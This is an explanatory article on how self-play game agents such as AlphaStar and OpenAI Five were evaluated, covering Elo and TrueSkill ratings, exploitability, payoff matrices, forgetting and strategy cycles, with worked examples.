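# How AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and other self-play systems were evaluated

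## What is being evaluated in a self-play league?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are game-playing programs from 2018 and 2019. DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. Each is a neural network that learned by reinforcement learning. It played a very large number of games, and training adjusted the network towards choices that had led to reward. Its opponents were versions of the same program or rival agents training alongside it. This arrangement, called self-play, gives a program as much practice as the computers can run. It also makes the program's strength hard to measure, because the only opponents available during training come from the same process as the program.

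### The two games

StarCraft II, published by Blizzard Entertainment, is a science-fiction war game usually played competitively one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different plans. Players start with a small base and a few workers, gather resources, and spend them on buildings and an army. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed. Both players act continuously, without turns, for about ten minutes. Most of what the opponent does stays hidden until scouted, so both players choose their plans partly by guessing. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the main paper on AlphaStar, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, puts the number of possible actions at each step at roughly 10<sup>26</sup>. No plan is best against every other plan. An early attack can beat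 a player who spent everything on workers but fail against one who built defences first, and the player who built defences falls behind one who spent on workers.

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete to destroy a structure in the enemy base called the ancient, which ends the game. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities and collects gold to make it stronger. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, making about 20,000 decisions per game. Strategy includes choosing heroes before play begins, from a pool of 117. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five supported 17 of them. OpenAI also removed a few items that let one player control several units at once. All measurements of OpenAI Five's strength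 therefore apply to this restricted version of the game.

### Self-play, checkpoints and leagues

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The appeal of self-play is that the opponent is always about the right strength to keep games close. If the opponent is so weak that the agent wins however it plays, the agent gets no signal about what to change.

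Self-play relies on the assumption that if each new version beats the one before, it also beats all the earlier ones, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. This holds in games where players can be ranked so that each one beats everyone ranked below it, but it fails in games with a rock-paper-scissors structure. In those games, training can cycle through the same strategies, with every version beating its predecessor but none becoming stronger overall.

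The standard remedy is to keep old versions of the agent as opponents. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are frozen copies of the agent, and add them to a pool of opponents for later games. OpenAI Five used the simplest form of this. It was one continuing agent, with five copies of a single network controlling the five heroes, and it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. Berner and colleagues kept the past versions to prevent what they call strategy collapse, in which an agent needs only a narrow set of tricks to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle anything else.

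When choosing among old versions, the system favored those that the current agent did not reliably beat. It added a copy of the current agent to the pool every ten iterations and gave each past version *i* a quality score *q<sub>i</sub>*. It drew version *i* with a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* proportional to e<sup>*q<sub>i</sub>*</sup>. If the current agent won, the old version's score dropped by 0.01/(*Np<sub>i</sub>*), where *N* is the size of the pool. If the current agent lost, the score did not change. Dividing by *p<sub>i</sub>* compensates for the fact that a rarely drawn version's score has fewer chances to drop.

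AlphaStar's league was a population of learning agents and frozen checkpoints that played against one another. Twelve agents learned at the same time. Three were main agents, one per race, and the other nine were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. A main agent played 35% of its games against the current main agents, 50% against past players from the whole league, and 15% against older main agents it could no longer beat and past main exploiters. When choosing past players, the league weighted each one by (1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>, where *x* is the main agent's win rate against it and *p* sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. A player that always lost to the main agent got a weight of zero.

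The two designs compare as follows, in the figures of Berner and colleagues and Vinyals and colleagues:

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agents | 1 | 12 |
| Human games used in training | None | 971,000 replays, which the agents first learned to imitate |
| Opponents | Itself and its own past | Main agents, exploiters and the frozen copies of both |
| Training time | 180 days, spread over ten months | 44 days |
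| Frozen players | A growing pool of past versions | Almost 900 |

The name AlphaStar also refers to an earlier system. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the project, describes a 14-day league that played only Protoss. New competitors branched off from existing ones, and each had its own learning objective. Much of the early publicity is about that version, not the twelve-agent league.

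Both ideas are still in use. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that race against their own checkpoints in 75% of training games and against a fixed league of other opponents in the rest.

### From win rates to a rating

A pool of hundreds of agents produces many thousands of win rates, and developers would like one number per agent. The usual tool is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess and which, as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes, now also ranks language models. Each player *i* has a rating *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the difference between two ratings gives a predicted probability that *i* beats *j*:

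$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 50 points raises the higher-rated player's expected score to about 57%, a lead of 100 to about 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, uses leads of 50 and 100 points as reference points. Expected scores depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes none of them, and the zero of the scale is a convention.

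After each game, a player's rating changes by *η*(*S* − *p̂*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *p̂* is the player's predicted chance of winning, and *η* is a step size, traditionally 16 or 32. For example, the formula gives a player rated 1500 a 36% chance of beating one rated 1600. If the lower-rated player wins and *η* = 32, that player gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the opponent loses the same amount.

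*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that, when every pairing counts equally, the ratings stop changing once each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. This condition depends only on totals, so two agents with the same total get identical ratings even if their wins came against quite different opponents.

TrueSkill, which OpenAI used, and MMR, the rating on the StarCraft II ladder, are related to Elo but use different scales. Elo ratings can also differ in scale from one another. Vinyals and colleagues write the formula for AlphaStar's internal ratings with *e* in place of 10, so a 400-point lead means a 73% predicted chance of winning. Ratings also depend on the other players in the pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the Elo scores of unchanged agents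 shifted significantly when the other agents in the pool changed.

### Rock, paper, scissors

The simplest case in which a rating fails has three agents, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Their results form a cycle, in which each agent beats one opponent and loses to the other. All three therefore get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even chance in every pairing, although the winner of each is certain.

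If we add a second copy of scissors, the rules of the game stay the same, but rock now wins two of its three pairings and paper wins only one. Solving the condition on totals puts rock about 92 points above the two scissors and paper about 92 below them. Elo now gives rock a 74% chance against paper, a match that rock always loses. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that, in general, copies of an agent inflate the rating of any agent that beats it, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) extends this point to agents that perform alike without being copies. This matters for self-play because neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are often near-copies.

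A different way to judge an agent is to ask how badly it could lose. The best response to an agent is the strategy that does best against it; Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also call it the agent's nemesis. Exploitability is the amount by which the nemesis wins. In a symmetric game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a strategy *π* is

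$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi)$$

where *u*(*π′*, *π*) is the average payoff to *π′* when it plays against *π*. Score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because paper wins every round. Lanctot and colleagues work with a set of old tournament bots, one of which plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors at random. Its nemesis always plays rock, wins 60% of the rounds and loses 20%, and so gains 0.4 per round, or 400 points over the tournament's standard game of 1,000 rounds.

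Playing each move a third of the time reduces exploitability to zero, because wins and losses balance whatever the opponent does. This is the Nash mixture of the three agents, which none of them can beat on average. When a game has no best agent, the Nash mixture is the nearest substitute. DeepMind used it that way in the first AlphaStar league, drawing the agents that would play professionals from the league's Nash mixture. The professionals therefore faced a sample from a team of agents. For the later system, Vinyals and colleagues tested the three main agents themselves.

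An agent can be hard to exploit and still do poorly at beating weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash mixture only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper wins every round. Lanctot and colleagues therefore argue that a good agent should both score well against a varied field and resist a nemesis, since neither measure is enough alone. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong chess player with one line that beats it has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns.

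Finding the exact best response is also hard in practice because it requires searching the whole game, and Timbers and colleagues put one form of two-player poker at around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Researchers can instead freeze an agent and train a new one solely to beat it. The amount the new agent wins is a lower bound on the frozen agent's exploitability. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker didn't learn well enough.

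### Four questions

"How good is it?" therefore splits into at least four questions, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

Is the agent improving? A rating against a fixed set of old opponents is a reasonable answer, as long as nobody changes the set.

An agent's worst result against its past versions is a better measure of whether it has forgotten anything than its average result, which can rise while one old opponent starts winning again. *ShuttleArena* similarly observes that its badminton players can be strong against recent opponents but vulnerable to an older style.

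An agent is exploitable if a determined opponent can beat it. An agent may beat all its earlier versions and still have a weakness that none of them tried to exploit. Testing for exploitability therefore requires an opponent devoted entirely to finding such a weakness.

Only games against people can show how an agent compares with them, and the result depends on which people play, under what rules and with how many attempts. Someone who plays the same agent twenty times can learn from the earlier games. Vinyals and colleagues note that their test on the public StarCraft II ladder does not directly measure how the agent would perform under such repeated play.

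Games inside the training population help answer the first three questions, but however many are played, they test an agent only against strategies the population contains. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this limit with a rock-paper-scissors league without scissors. Paper wins all its games against rock, has the top rating, has forgotten nothing, and makes up the whole Nash mixture. Its exploitability is zero when measured inside the league but 1 in the full game, where scissors beats it.

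Lanctot and colleagues measured this gap for their 43 rock-paper-scissors bots. They took the worst loss each bot suffered against any other member of the population, then trained new agents specifically to beat that bot. On average, the worst loss within the population was about 75% as large as the loss to the new agents. Those bots came mostly from different programmers with different ideas, so there is no reason to expect a league descended from a single starting network to expose its members' weaknesses as well.

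DeepMind and OpenAI both tried to widen the range of strategies their agents played. AlphaStar's agents began by imitating human replays, and during training some of their reward came from following build orders sampled from those replays. OpenAI randomised the heroes and the items they bought. These measures make it less likely that the league lacks a strategy that would beat its top agents, but win rates within the league cannot show whether one is still missing.

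## How did OpenAI Five track its progress during training?

An agent that plays most of its games against its latest version wins about half of them however strong it gets, so those results can't show whether it is improving. OpenAI therefore measured progress in separate games against opponents that no longer changed.

OpenAI had already used ratings to track an earlier bot, which played one-against-one Dota 2. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) charted the bot's rating, based on games between its versions, and called the curve "surprisingly linear". On a rating scale, equal gains multiply the odds of winning by roughly equal factors, so a straight line means that the bot's odds of beating any fixed older version grew exponentially. The gains came from new features and better algorithms as well as larger training runs, so the curve tracked the whole project rather than a single run.

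By June 2018, when OpenAI (2018) announced the five-player system, every experiment included machines that tested the current agent against reference agents. In an early milestone, the 23 April 2018 version of OpenAI Five was the first to beat a bot that followed hand-written rules. Berner and colleagues describe the final form of the test, which used 83 frozen agents.

### Rating a new version

The rating system was TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill(TM)*, present as a generalisation of Elo. TrueSkill stores an estimate of each player's skill together with the uncertainty of that estimate, so a player's first games move the rating a lot and later ones move it less. OpenAI set the starting uncertainty to 25/3, or about 8.3 points. It also turned off the setting that lets a player's skill drift between games, which makes sense for a frozen network. The procedure ran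 as follows:

1. The reference agents played many games against one another, and TrueSkill turned the results into ratings. OpenAI then shifted the scale so that an agent acting at random had a rating of 0.
2. During training, a dedicated group of computers downloaded the newest version of the agent. It started with the previous version's final rating.
3. The new version played reference agents within about 10 points of its own rating, which means opponents it would beat between 15% and 85% of the time.
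4. After each game, TrueSkill adjusted the new version's rating and left the reference agent's rating alone.
5. After 750 games, the system recorded the rating and moved on to whichever version was then the newest. A reading arrived about every two hours.

The 10-point limit reduces the number of games needed to estimate an agent's rating. A game against an opponent the agent beats 99% of the time provides about 4% as much information about its rating as an even game. Holding the reference ratings constant keeps the rating scale fixed, which an ordinary Elo pool does not do.

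OpenAI estimates that a rating gap of 8.3 points corresponds to a win rate of roughly 80%. If that is right, chance alone shifts a rating based on 750 games by only about half a point. Training runs vary more. When Berner and colleagues repeated one small run four times with identical settings, the ratings varied by about 2 points, so a design change that seems to add one point may have had no effect.

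The rating also served as a stopwatch for comparing training methods. For any rating *T*, OpenAI defined the speedup of an experiment as

$$\text{speedup}(T) = \frac{\text{versions the baseline needs to first reach } T}{\text{versions the experiment needs to first reach } T}$$

In one test, processing eight times as much data in each training step meant that training reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. In another, enlarging the pool of heroes from 17 to 80 slowed early training by only about 20%. Each experiment covered about a week of small-scale training, and its ratings stayed far below those at which OpenAI Five played professionals.

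### From random play to 254

The version that beat the world champions in April 2019 had a rating of 254, the highest in the pool. A gap of 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate, so this version was about thirty such steps above random play. The hand-written bot, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, was rated about 105, or about eighteen steps below the version that beat the champions. Most of the reference agents came from OpenAI Five's training history, with a few from smaller experiments at the lower end, so the upper part of the scale mainly compares OpenAI Five with earlier versions of itself.

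Nobody can check the full length of such a chain by playing games. An 80% win rate means odds of four to one, and on an Elo-style scale thirty such steps multiply to odds of about 10<sup>18</sup> to one. The number 254 is a sum of many comparisons between agents close in skill, and it predicts results between agents far apart in skill only if those differences can be added together.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo assumes more than a consistent order of players. It also requires the logarithms of the odds to add, which they need not do even in a game without cycles. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, Elo implies that A beats C about 94% of the time. In a real game, A could beat C 80% or 99% of the time and the players would still rank in the same order.

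Their example shows that this can put players in the wrong order. Suppose that A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player, since it usually beats both of the others. But Elo sets ratings so that each player's predicted total matches its actual total, and B's total of 1.40 (0.45 against A plus 0.95 against C) is higher than A's 1.10. Elo therefore rates B above A and wrongly predicts that B will usually beat A. TrueSkill uses a slightly different curve but also places players on a single scale, so it has the same kind of weakness. A pool full of near-copies may worsen the problem, since *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* finds that they can make Elo's prediction errors grow very quickly.

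The 10-point limit also has a drawback here. A version rated 250 would normally play only reference agents rated 240 or higher, which leaves out most of the pool. If that version had lost the ability to beat an agent rated 180, its rating wouldn't have fallen, because the two would never have played. The automatic rating worked well for checking whether the newest version was better than its recent predecessors, but it would almost never show that a version had forgotten how to beat older opponents.

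The scale also has no top, because no perfect Dota 2 player exists. OpenAI had to anchor it at the bottom instead, so a rating showed how much an agent had improved but not how much it could still improve. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also anchors its scale at the bottom, by subtracting the rating of a random policy from the Elo of each trained agent. Some simpler games allow an anchor at the top. In Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides, a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets MoHex's rating at zero, so every other rating shows the distance from perfect play.

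Ratings from different pools of players aren't comparable either. OpenAI gave its best one-against-one bot a TrueSkill of 90 and put semi-professional players at about 70, but those ratings came from a different game and a different set of opponents than OpenAI Five's. To relate the five-player scale to human skill, Berner and colleagues marked the points on the curve where OpenAI Five began to beat particular human teams, though only as informal context.

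### The old opponents as a second gauge

The scores used to choose past versions as training opponents were another sign of progress. Each past version had a quality score that determined how often it was chosen. Every time it lost to the current agent, its score fell by 0.01/(*Np<sub>i</sub>*), where *N* is the number of versions in the pool and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of choosing that version. A newly added version started with the highest score in the pool at that time.

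To see what the scores measure, consider one game against a past opponent. The system picks version *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the current agent then wins with some probability *w<sub>i</sub>*. The expected change in the score is

$$-\,p_i \times w_i \times \frac{0.01}{N p_i} = -\frac{0.01\, w_i}{N}$$

Because the selection probability cancels, a version's score falls at a rate that depends on how easily the current agent beats it, not on how often the two meet. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 versions, and the agent always beats one of them but beats another only half the time. After 200,000 games against past opponents, the gap between their scores has grown by 1, which multiplies the harder opponent's chance of being selected, relative to the easier one's, by about 2.7.

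Berner and colleagues plotted these probabilities at several moments in early training. When the agent was improving quickly, the probabilities dropped steeply for older versions, because the agent had learned to beat all but its recent versions. Later, the probabilities dropped more gradually with age and many more past versions stayed in use. The researchers took this as a sign that progress was slowing.

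That reading is plausible, but the slope could also be flat because the agent has begun to lose to old versions again, which would keep them in use as well. Such a relapse would also show up slowly in the scores, because the update rule never raises them. An old version that starts winning becomes more likely to be chosen as an opponent only as the scores of the others fall. Distinguishing slow progress from forgetting requires the win rates against individual old versions, which DeepMind examined for AlphaStar.

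### Measuring an agent while the game changes

During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, the game's publisher, Valve, released new versions with different items, abilities and maps, and OpenAI kept adding inputs and actions to the network. Earlier in the project, OpenAI had retrained from scratch after each major revision. OpenAI (2018) reported that by August 2018 it had instead carried one set of parameters through six revisions. It called this technique surgery and used it more than twenty times over the whole run.

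The simplest kind of surgery adds a new input, such as a timer for when certain creatures will appear. OpenAI connected the new input to the network with weights of zero, so at first the agent behaved exactly as before. Training could then move the weights away from zero if the input proved useful. Some changes could not preserve the agent's behavior exactly. When OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory layer, it set the new weights to small random numbers, making them as large as it could without noticeably lowering the agent's TrueSkill.

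OpenAI also used the TrueSkill rating to decide how quickly to introduce new actions. It usually raised the share of training games that included a new action gradually, from none to all. If the rating fell, the team went back and tried again more slowly. It learned to be gradual from its experience with buyback, an action that lets a player pay to return a dead hero to the game at once. When OpenAI first gave the network control of buyback in every game, the agent used it badly, adapted its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks, and dropped significantly in skill.

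The frozen opponents also needed surgery, since they ran on the same code as the current agent. Berner and colleagues warn that if surgery made these opponents play worse, the training pool would be permanently weaker.

Two agents can only play each other on the same version of the game, so OpenAI upgraded the code of its older agents to run on newer versions. Even when the upgrade worked perfectly, the older agents had not practiced with the new items, heroes or actions, which gave newer agents an advantage. The newer agents' ratings were therefore too high relative to those of older agents, a bias that Berner and colleagues call metric inflation.

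OpenAI used the final version of the game to rate every agent on OpenAI Five's published progress curve, including those that had trained on earlier versions. The curve bends noticeably in December 2018, when OpenAI gave the network control of buyback and moved to version 7.20 of the game within a week. Berner and colleagues believe that the mismatch between the games used for training and for rating contributed to the bend. Part of the apparent burst of learning may just reflect agents starting to train on a game closer to the one used for rating.

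After the match in April 2019, OpenAI (2019) reported that the winning version beat the August 2018 version, which had lost two games to professionals, 99.9% of the time. It credited the improvement to eight times as much training compute. The same bias affects this result. OpenAI notes in a footnote that it ran the comparison on the current patch, which favours the newer agent, and that it had no other way to compare agents trained on different versions of the game.

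The August version was at a particular disadvantage because it had barely adapted even to the rules of its own matches. In Dota 2, a courier carries items from the shop to the heroes. The normal game gives each team one courier, which can die, but OpenAI Five had trained with a separate invulnerable courier for each hero. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that training with a single courier began only six days before the matches. The April version had trained under that rule for eight months and had also trained on every later patch.

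It is unknown how much of the 99.9% comes from such differences. They probably don't account for all of it, because the newer version also did far better against professionals. But 99.9% corresponds to a lead of thirty points or more on OpenAI's calibration, and that lead may not all be skill. Repeating the comparison on the August patch would have favoured the older agent, and the two results together would have bounded the true difference.

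### Faults that a rising curve can hide

An agent's rating can rise even when something is badly wrong with its training, because the ratings from a single run don't show how much better the agent could have been. After OpenAI Five had beaten amateur teams in 2018, OpenAI found several bugs in the code, including one that heavily penalized heroes for reaching level 25. It used a run with the bugs fixed as a comparison.

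While debugging a failed surgery, a member of the team found that replacing a certain set of 128 learned parameters with zeros made the agent better. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original.

The parameters were left over from when OpenAI varied how far each hero shared in its teammates' rewards, a setting it called team spirit. The network used 128 numbers to represent the setting's current value. OpenAI soon stopped varying it, but its surgery tools could not easily remove an input, so the numbers stayed and were the same whatever happened in the game. Their effect was equivalent to adding a constant elsewhere in the network. There was no reason for zero to be a special value, and when the team moved the parameters in other, random directions, the agent always got worse.

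Setting the parameters to zero raised the win rate, but Berner and colleagues could not explain why. They suggested that training had not produced this change because it left the shaped reward about the same. OpenAI Five learned from this reward, which gave points for gold, kills and damaged buildings as well as for winning.

The rating curve was not much help either. An agent that beats another 55% of the time rates only a little over one TrueSkill point higher, which is less than the normal variation between identical training runs. TrueSkill was based on wins, which were the right thing to measure, but it rated only the agents that training produced, so it could not identify a similar agent that played better.

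### Rerun

The ten-month run had accumulated bugs, abandoned ideas and rule changes. To measure how much these had set training back, and how much surgery had helped, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. Training began on 18 May 2019 and took two months. It used the final version of the game, the final network design and a simpler training schedule based on what the team had learned.

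The reference pool soon helped OpenAI detect a problem in Rerun's training. The agents began to buy the Divine Rapier, a very powerful item that drops when its owner dies, letting either team pick it up. As they used it more, both their reward and their TrueSkill fell. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without letting the agents buy the item, TrueSkill kept rising.

Self-play results alone could have hidden this decline, because if both teams misuse the same item, each still wins half the games. The reference agents were frozen, so when the learner lost skill, it lost more games against them.

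The original run did not have this trouble. Berner and colleagues suspect this was because OpenAI added the Rapier to that run only after raising team spirit to its maximum, where all five heroes share every reward equally. Rerun had the item from the start, when each hero was still rewarded mostly for what it did itself. An item that can suddenly change hands makes rewards more erratic, and this may have kept the agent from learning to judge how well a game was going. They did not test this explanation.

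Rerun reached a rating of 210 after 13 days, but needed another 29 to reach 258. The slowdown is partly due to the scale, since learning to beat a bad player consistently is easier than learning to beat a good one. By the end, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, having used about a fifth as much training compute. OpenAI stopped training Rerun before the planned schedule finished, while its rating was still rising.

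Rerun showed that the original agent had levelled off before nearing the limit of what the method could do, which the original agent's curve alone could not reveal. Such limits are hard to identify. In a later study of one-against-one Dota 2, *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained networks of many sizes and found that TrueSkill followed a smooth trend as compute increased, except at the higher ratings. They conjectured that their family of networks had a maximum attainable rating, but had too little data at that level to determine it. OpenAI Five's plateau cannot have been this kind of limit, because Rerun went past it with the same network design.

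The 98% figure needs the same kind of caution as the 99.9%, but less of it. Rerun had trained only on the final version of the game, while OpenAI Five switched to that version on 5 April 2019 and was shut down 17 days later. Rerun's greater familiarity with that version may explain some of the margin, but probably not most of it, since OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions on the same version.

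Rerun also became too strong to measure against the existing reference agents. A 98% win rate implies a lead of about twenty points or more, which would put Rerun too far above the strongest reference agent to be matched with it under the 10-point rule. OpenAI had handled this problem throughout the project by adding stronger agents to the pool as the learner improved, mostly past versions of the learner itself. OpenAI's published list of major matches against people ends in April 2019, a month before Rerun began.

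## What do games between checkpoints reveal?

The win rates between checkpoints, which help tell slow progress from forgetting, can be recorded in one table called a payoff matrix. DeepMind kept one for AlphaStar throughout training because the league used it to choose opponents.

### Reading a payoff matrix

Each frozen checkpoint has a row and a column, ordered from oldest to newest. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the percentage of games that checkpoint *i* won against checkpoint *j*. Entries on the diagonal are 50% because a checkpoint wins half its games against a copy of itself. If *i* beats *j* in 70% of games, the entry for *j* against *i* is 30%, so the half below the diagonal, where the rows of newer checkpoints meet the columns of older ones, contains all the information.

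When progress is steady, every entry below the diagonal exceeds 50%. These entries usually rise with distance from the diagonal, because an agent has a bigger edge over a distant ancestor than over its predecessor. If wins are blue and losses red, as in the matrix that Vinyals and colleagues published, the triangle below the diagonal is all blue.

Forgetting appears as a pale or red patch in that triangle. The column for an old version lists its successors' results against it in order, so reading down the column shows when the forgetting began. Falling numbers mean that later agents lost an ability that earlier ones had. A fall from 95% to 60% is a sign of forgetting even though the newest agent still beats the old version in most games. A single low entry is weaker evidence, because the agents may never have learned to beat that opponent.

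Cycles are harder to see. If the matrix contains one, no reordering of the rows and columns produces a clean triangle.

AlphaStar's league of almost 900 players has about 400,000 pairings, so filling the full matrix with 100 games per pairing would take about 40 million games. Even then, the standard error of an entry near 50% would be about five percentage points. Training games supplied many of the results, and DeepMind ran extra machines to improve the estimates.

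### A worked example

Suppose that a developer saves four checkpoints, v1 to v4. Each beats its predecessor 70% of the time, but v4 wins only 35% of its games against v1. With made-up figures for the two remaining pairings, the matrix looks like this:

| Win rate of row against column | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 50% | 30% | 45% | 65% |
| v2 | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| v3 | 55% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
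| v4 | 35% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

If v2, v3 and v4 each win 70% of their games against the version before, a developer who makes only those comparisons concludes that training is going well. On an Elo-style scale, the odds from the three steps multiply to almost 13 to 1, so v4 would beat v1 about 93% of the time.

The mean win rate against all past versions also fails to show the problem. It is 62.5% for v3 and 65% for v4, so v4 looks like an improvement. Its 90% win rate against v2 more than offsets its losses to v1. A rating fitted to the whole table would also put v4 first, because v4 has the highest total.

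The minimum win rate against past versions falls from 55% for v3 to 35% for v4. None of the other measures here shows this decline, which comes from the first column, where the win rate drops from 70% to 55% to 35%.

The minimum win rate against past versions tends to be too low, because some estimates fall below the true rate by chance. If an agent truly beat each of fifty past versions 70% of the time, and each estimate came from 100 games, the lowest estimate would typically be about 60%. The past versions also include the immediate predecessor, so an agent that improves slowly can have a minimum of 52% without having forgotten anything. A minimum clearly below 50% is stronger evidence of forgetting, since slow progress alone can't produce it.

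### What plain self-play forgot

Vinyals and colleagues used this minimum to compare four ways of choosing opponents. This was one of AlphaStar's ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes.

| Training method | Opponents | Elo | Minimum win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | The current agent | 1,519 | 46% |
| Fictitious self-play | All past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
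| Prioritised fictitious self-play | Past versions, mainly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | Both kinds | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play had almost as high an Elo rating as the mixture that DeepMind chose. A lead of 21 points on this scale means winning only 51% or 52% of games. But plain self-play had a much lower minimum win rate against the agent's past versions. DeepMind took the lowest win rate at each point in training and averaged these over time, so plain self-play's 46% means that the agent typically lost more than half its games against the past version it did worst against.

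Fictitious self-play, by contrast, retained what it had learned but learned slowly, because it spent many games on opponents it already beat nearly every time. Neither column of the table would have been enough on its own to choose a method.

Elo ratings didn't show the forgetting, partly because of the choice of opponents. Each rating came from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents: 17 that DeepMind had trained in particular strategies, and 40 early, fairly weak Protoss players from the full league. An agent could lose to its own earlier versions and still do well on average against these opponents. The forgetting barely affected the agent's results in this test, but it could do more harm against opponents who choose their strategy to exploit it, as a person who plays the agent repeatedly can.

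The experiment was also much smaller than the full league. It used one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games and no exploiters, and it stopped after 10<sup>10</sup> steps, which would take a little over two days at the full run's speed. The full run lasted 44 days, so its agents had more past versions to keep beating and more time to forget how to beat them. The published chart gives one value per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between repeated runs. A 25-point gap is probably too large to be chance, but the differences among 69%, 70% and 71% mean little.

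A recent experiment with a card game also found that practice against old versions can slow learning. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for a four-player game in which players race to get rid of their cards. Some agents practised against their current version and others against past checkpoints. Against the best of three hand-written bots, agents trained against their current version won 43.5% of games and those trained against past checkpoints won 40.6%, while an even share would be 25%. With 1,000 test games and one training run for each, that difference could be luck. With another learning algorithm and a weaker bot, the gap was about six points, 50.2% to 44.1%.

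Patwa suggests that playing old checkpoints uses up practice on mistakes the agent can already punish, and expects they might help more in longer training. Each agent trained for only 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. Because the test opponents were fixed bots, the tests measured how fast the agents learned but not whether they forgot what they had learned. The AlphaStar ablation shows that results on these two measures can differ widely.

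Language models that train on their own output can lose abilities too. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) follows a model whose performance peaked around step 50 and had collapsed by step 150. The researchers started a new 20-step run from each of these checkpoints. By the end, the model restarted from the peak solved 81% of test problems at the first attempt, while the one restarted from the collapsed checkpoint solved none. Penalties meant to limit how far training changed the model did not prevent the collapse. An ordinary test score can detect this kind of forgetting because the set of problems is fixed. The models did not play against their older versions, so the experiment did not test for cycles.

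### Three million cycles

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) counts cycles of three agents using a matrix *A*, which has a 1 wherever the row agent beats the column agent and a 0 elsewhere. Each diagonal entry of *A*<sup>3</sup> is the number of three-agent cycles that include the corresponding agent. For v1 to v4 the entries are 2, 1, 1 and 2. They add up to six, but this counts each cycle three times, once per member, so there are two cycles. In one, v4 beats v2, v2 beats v1 and v1 beats v4. The other has v3 in place of v2.

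Longer cycles are much harder to count. But if every pairing has a winner, any longer cycle includes three agents that form a cycle of their own, so finding no three-agent cycles rules out longer ones too.

Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three agents in AlphaStar's full league in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter, and around 200 among the main agents alone. Their published matrix shows only Protoss against Protoss, but the counts cover all three races.

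Almost 900 players form about 120 million groups of three, so roughly one group in 40 is a cycle that includes an exploiter. If a coin flip chose a clear winner for every pairing, one group in four would be a cycle. Even with the exploiters included, the league had far fewer cycles than chance would produce.

The league saved a copy of each main agent about twice a day, so there were probably 250 to 300 copies in total, which make a few million possible groups of three. Fewer than one in 10,000 of those groups was a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and Vinyals and colleagues describe their behaviour as transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C.

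The 70% threshold excludes cycles that come from noisy estimates, but it also excludes mild ones. It would leave out both cycles in the worked example, because v1 beats v4 only 65% of the time. The main agents may therefore have a larger number of weaker cycles that aren't included in the count of 200. Some of the cycles may also result more from the three races than from forgetting. For example, a Protoss agent might beat a Terran agent, which beats a Zerg agent, which beats the Protoss agent.

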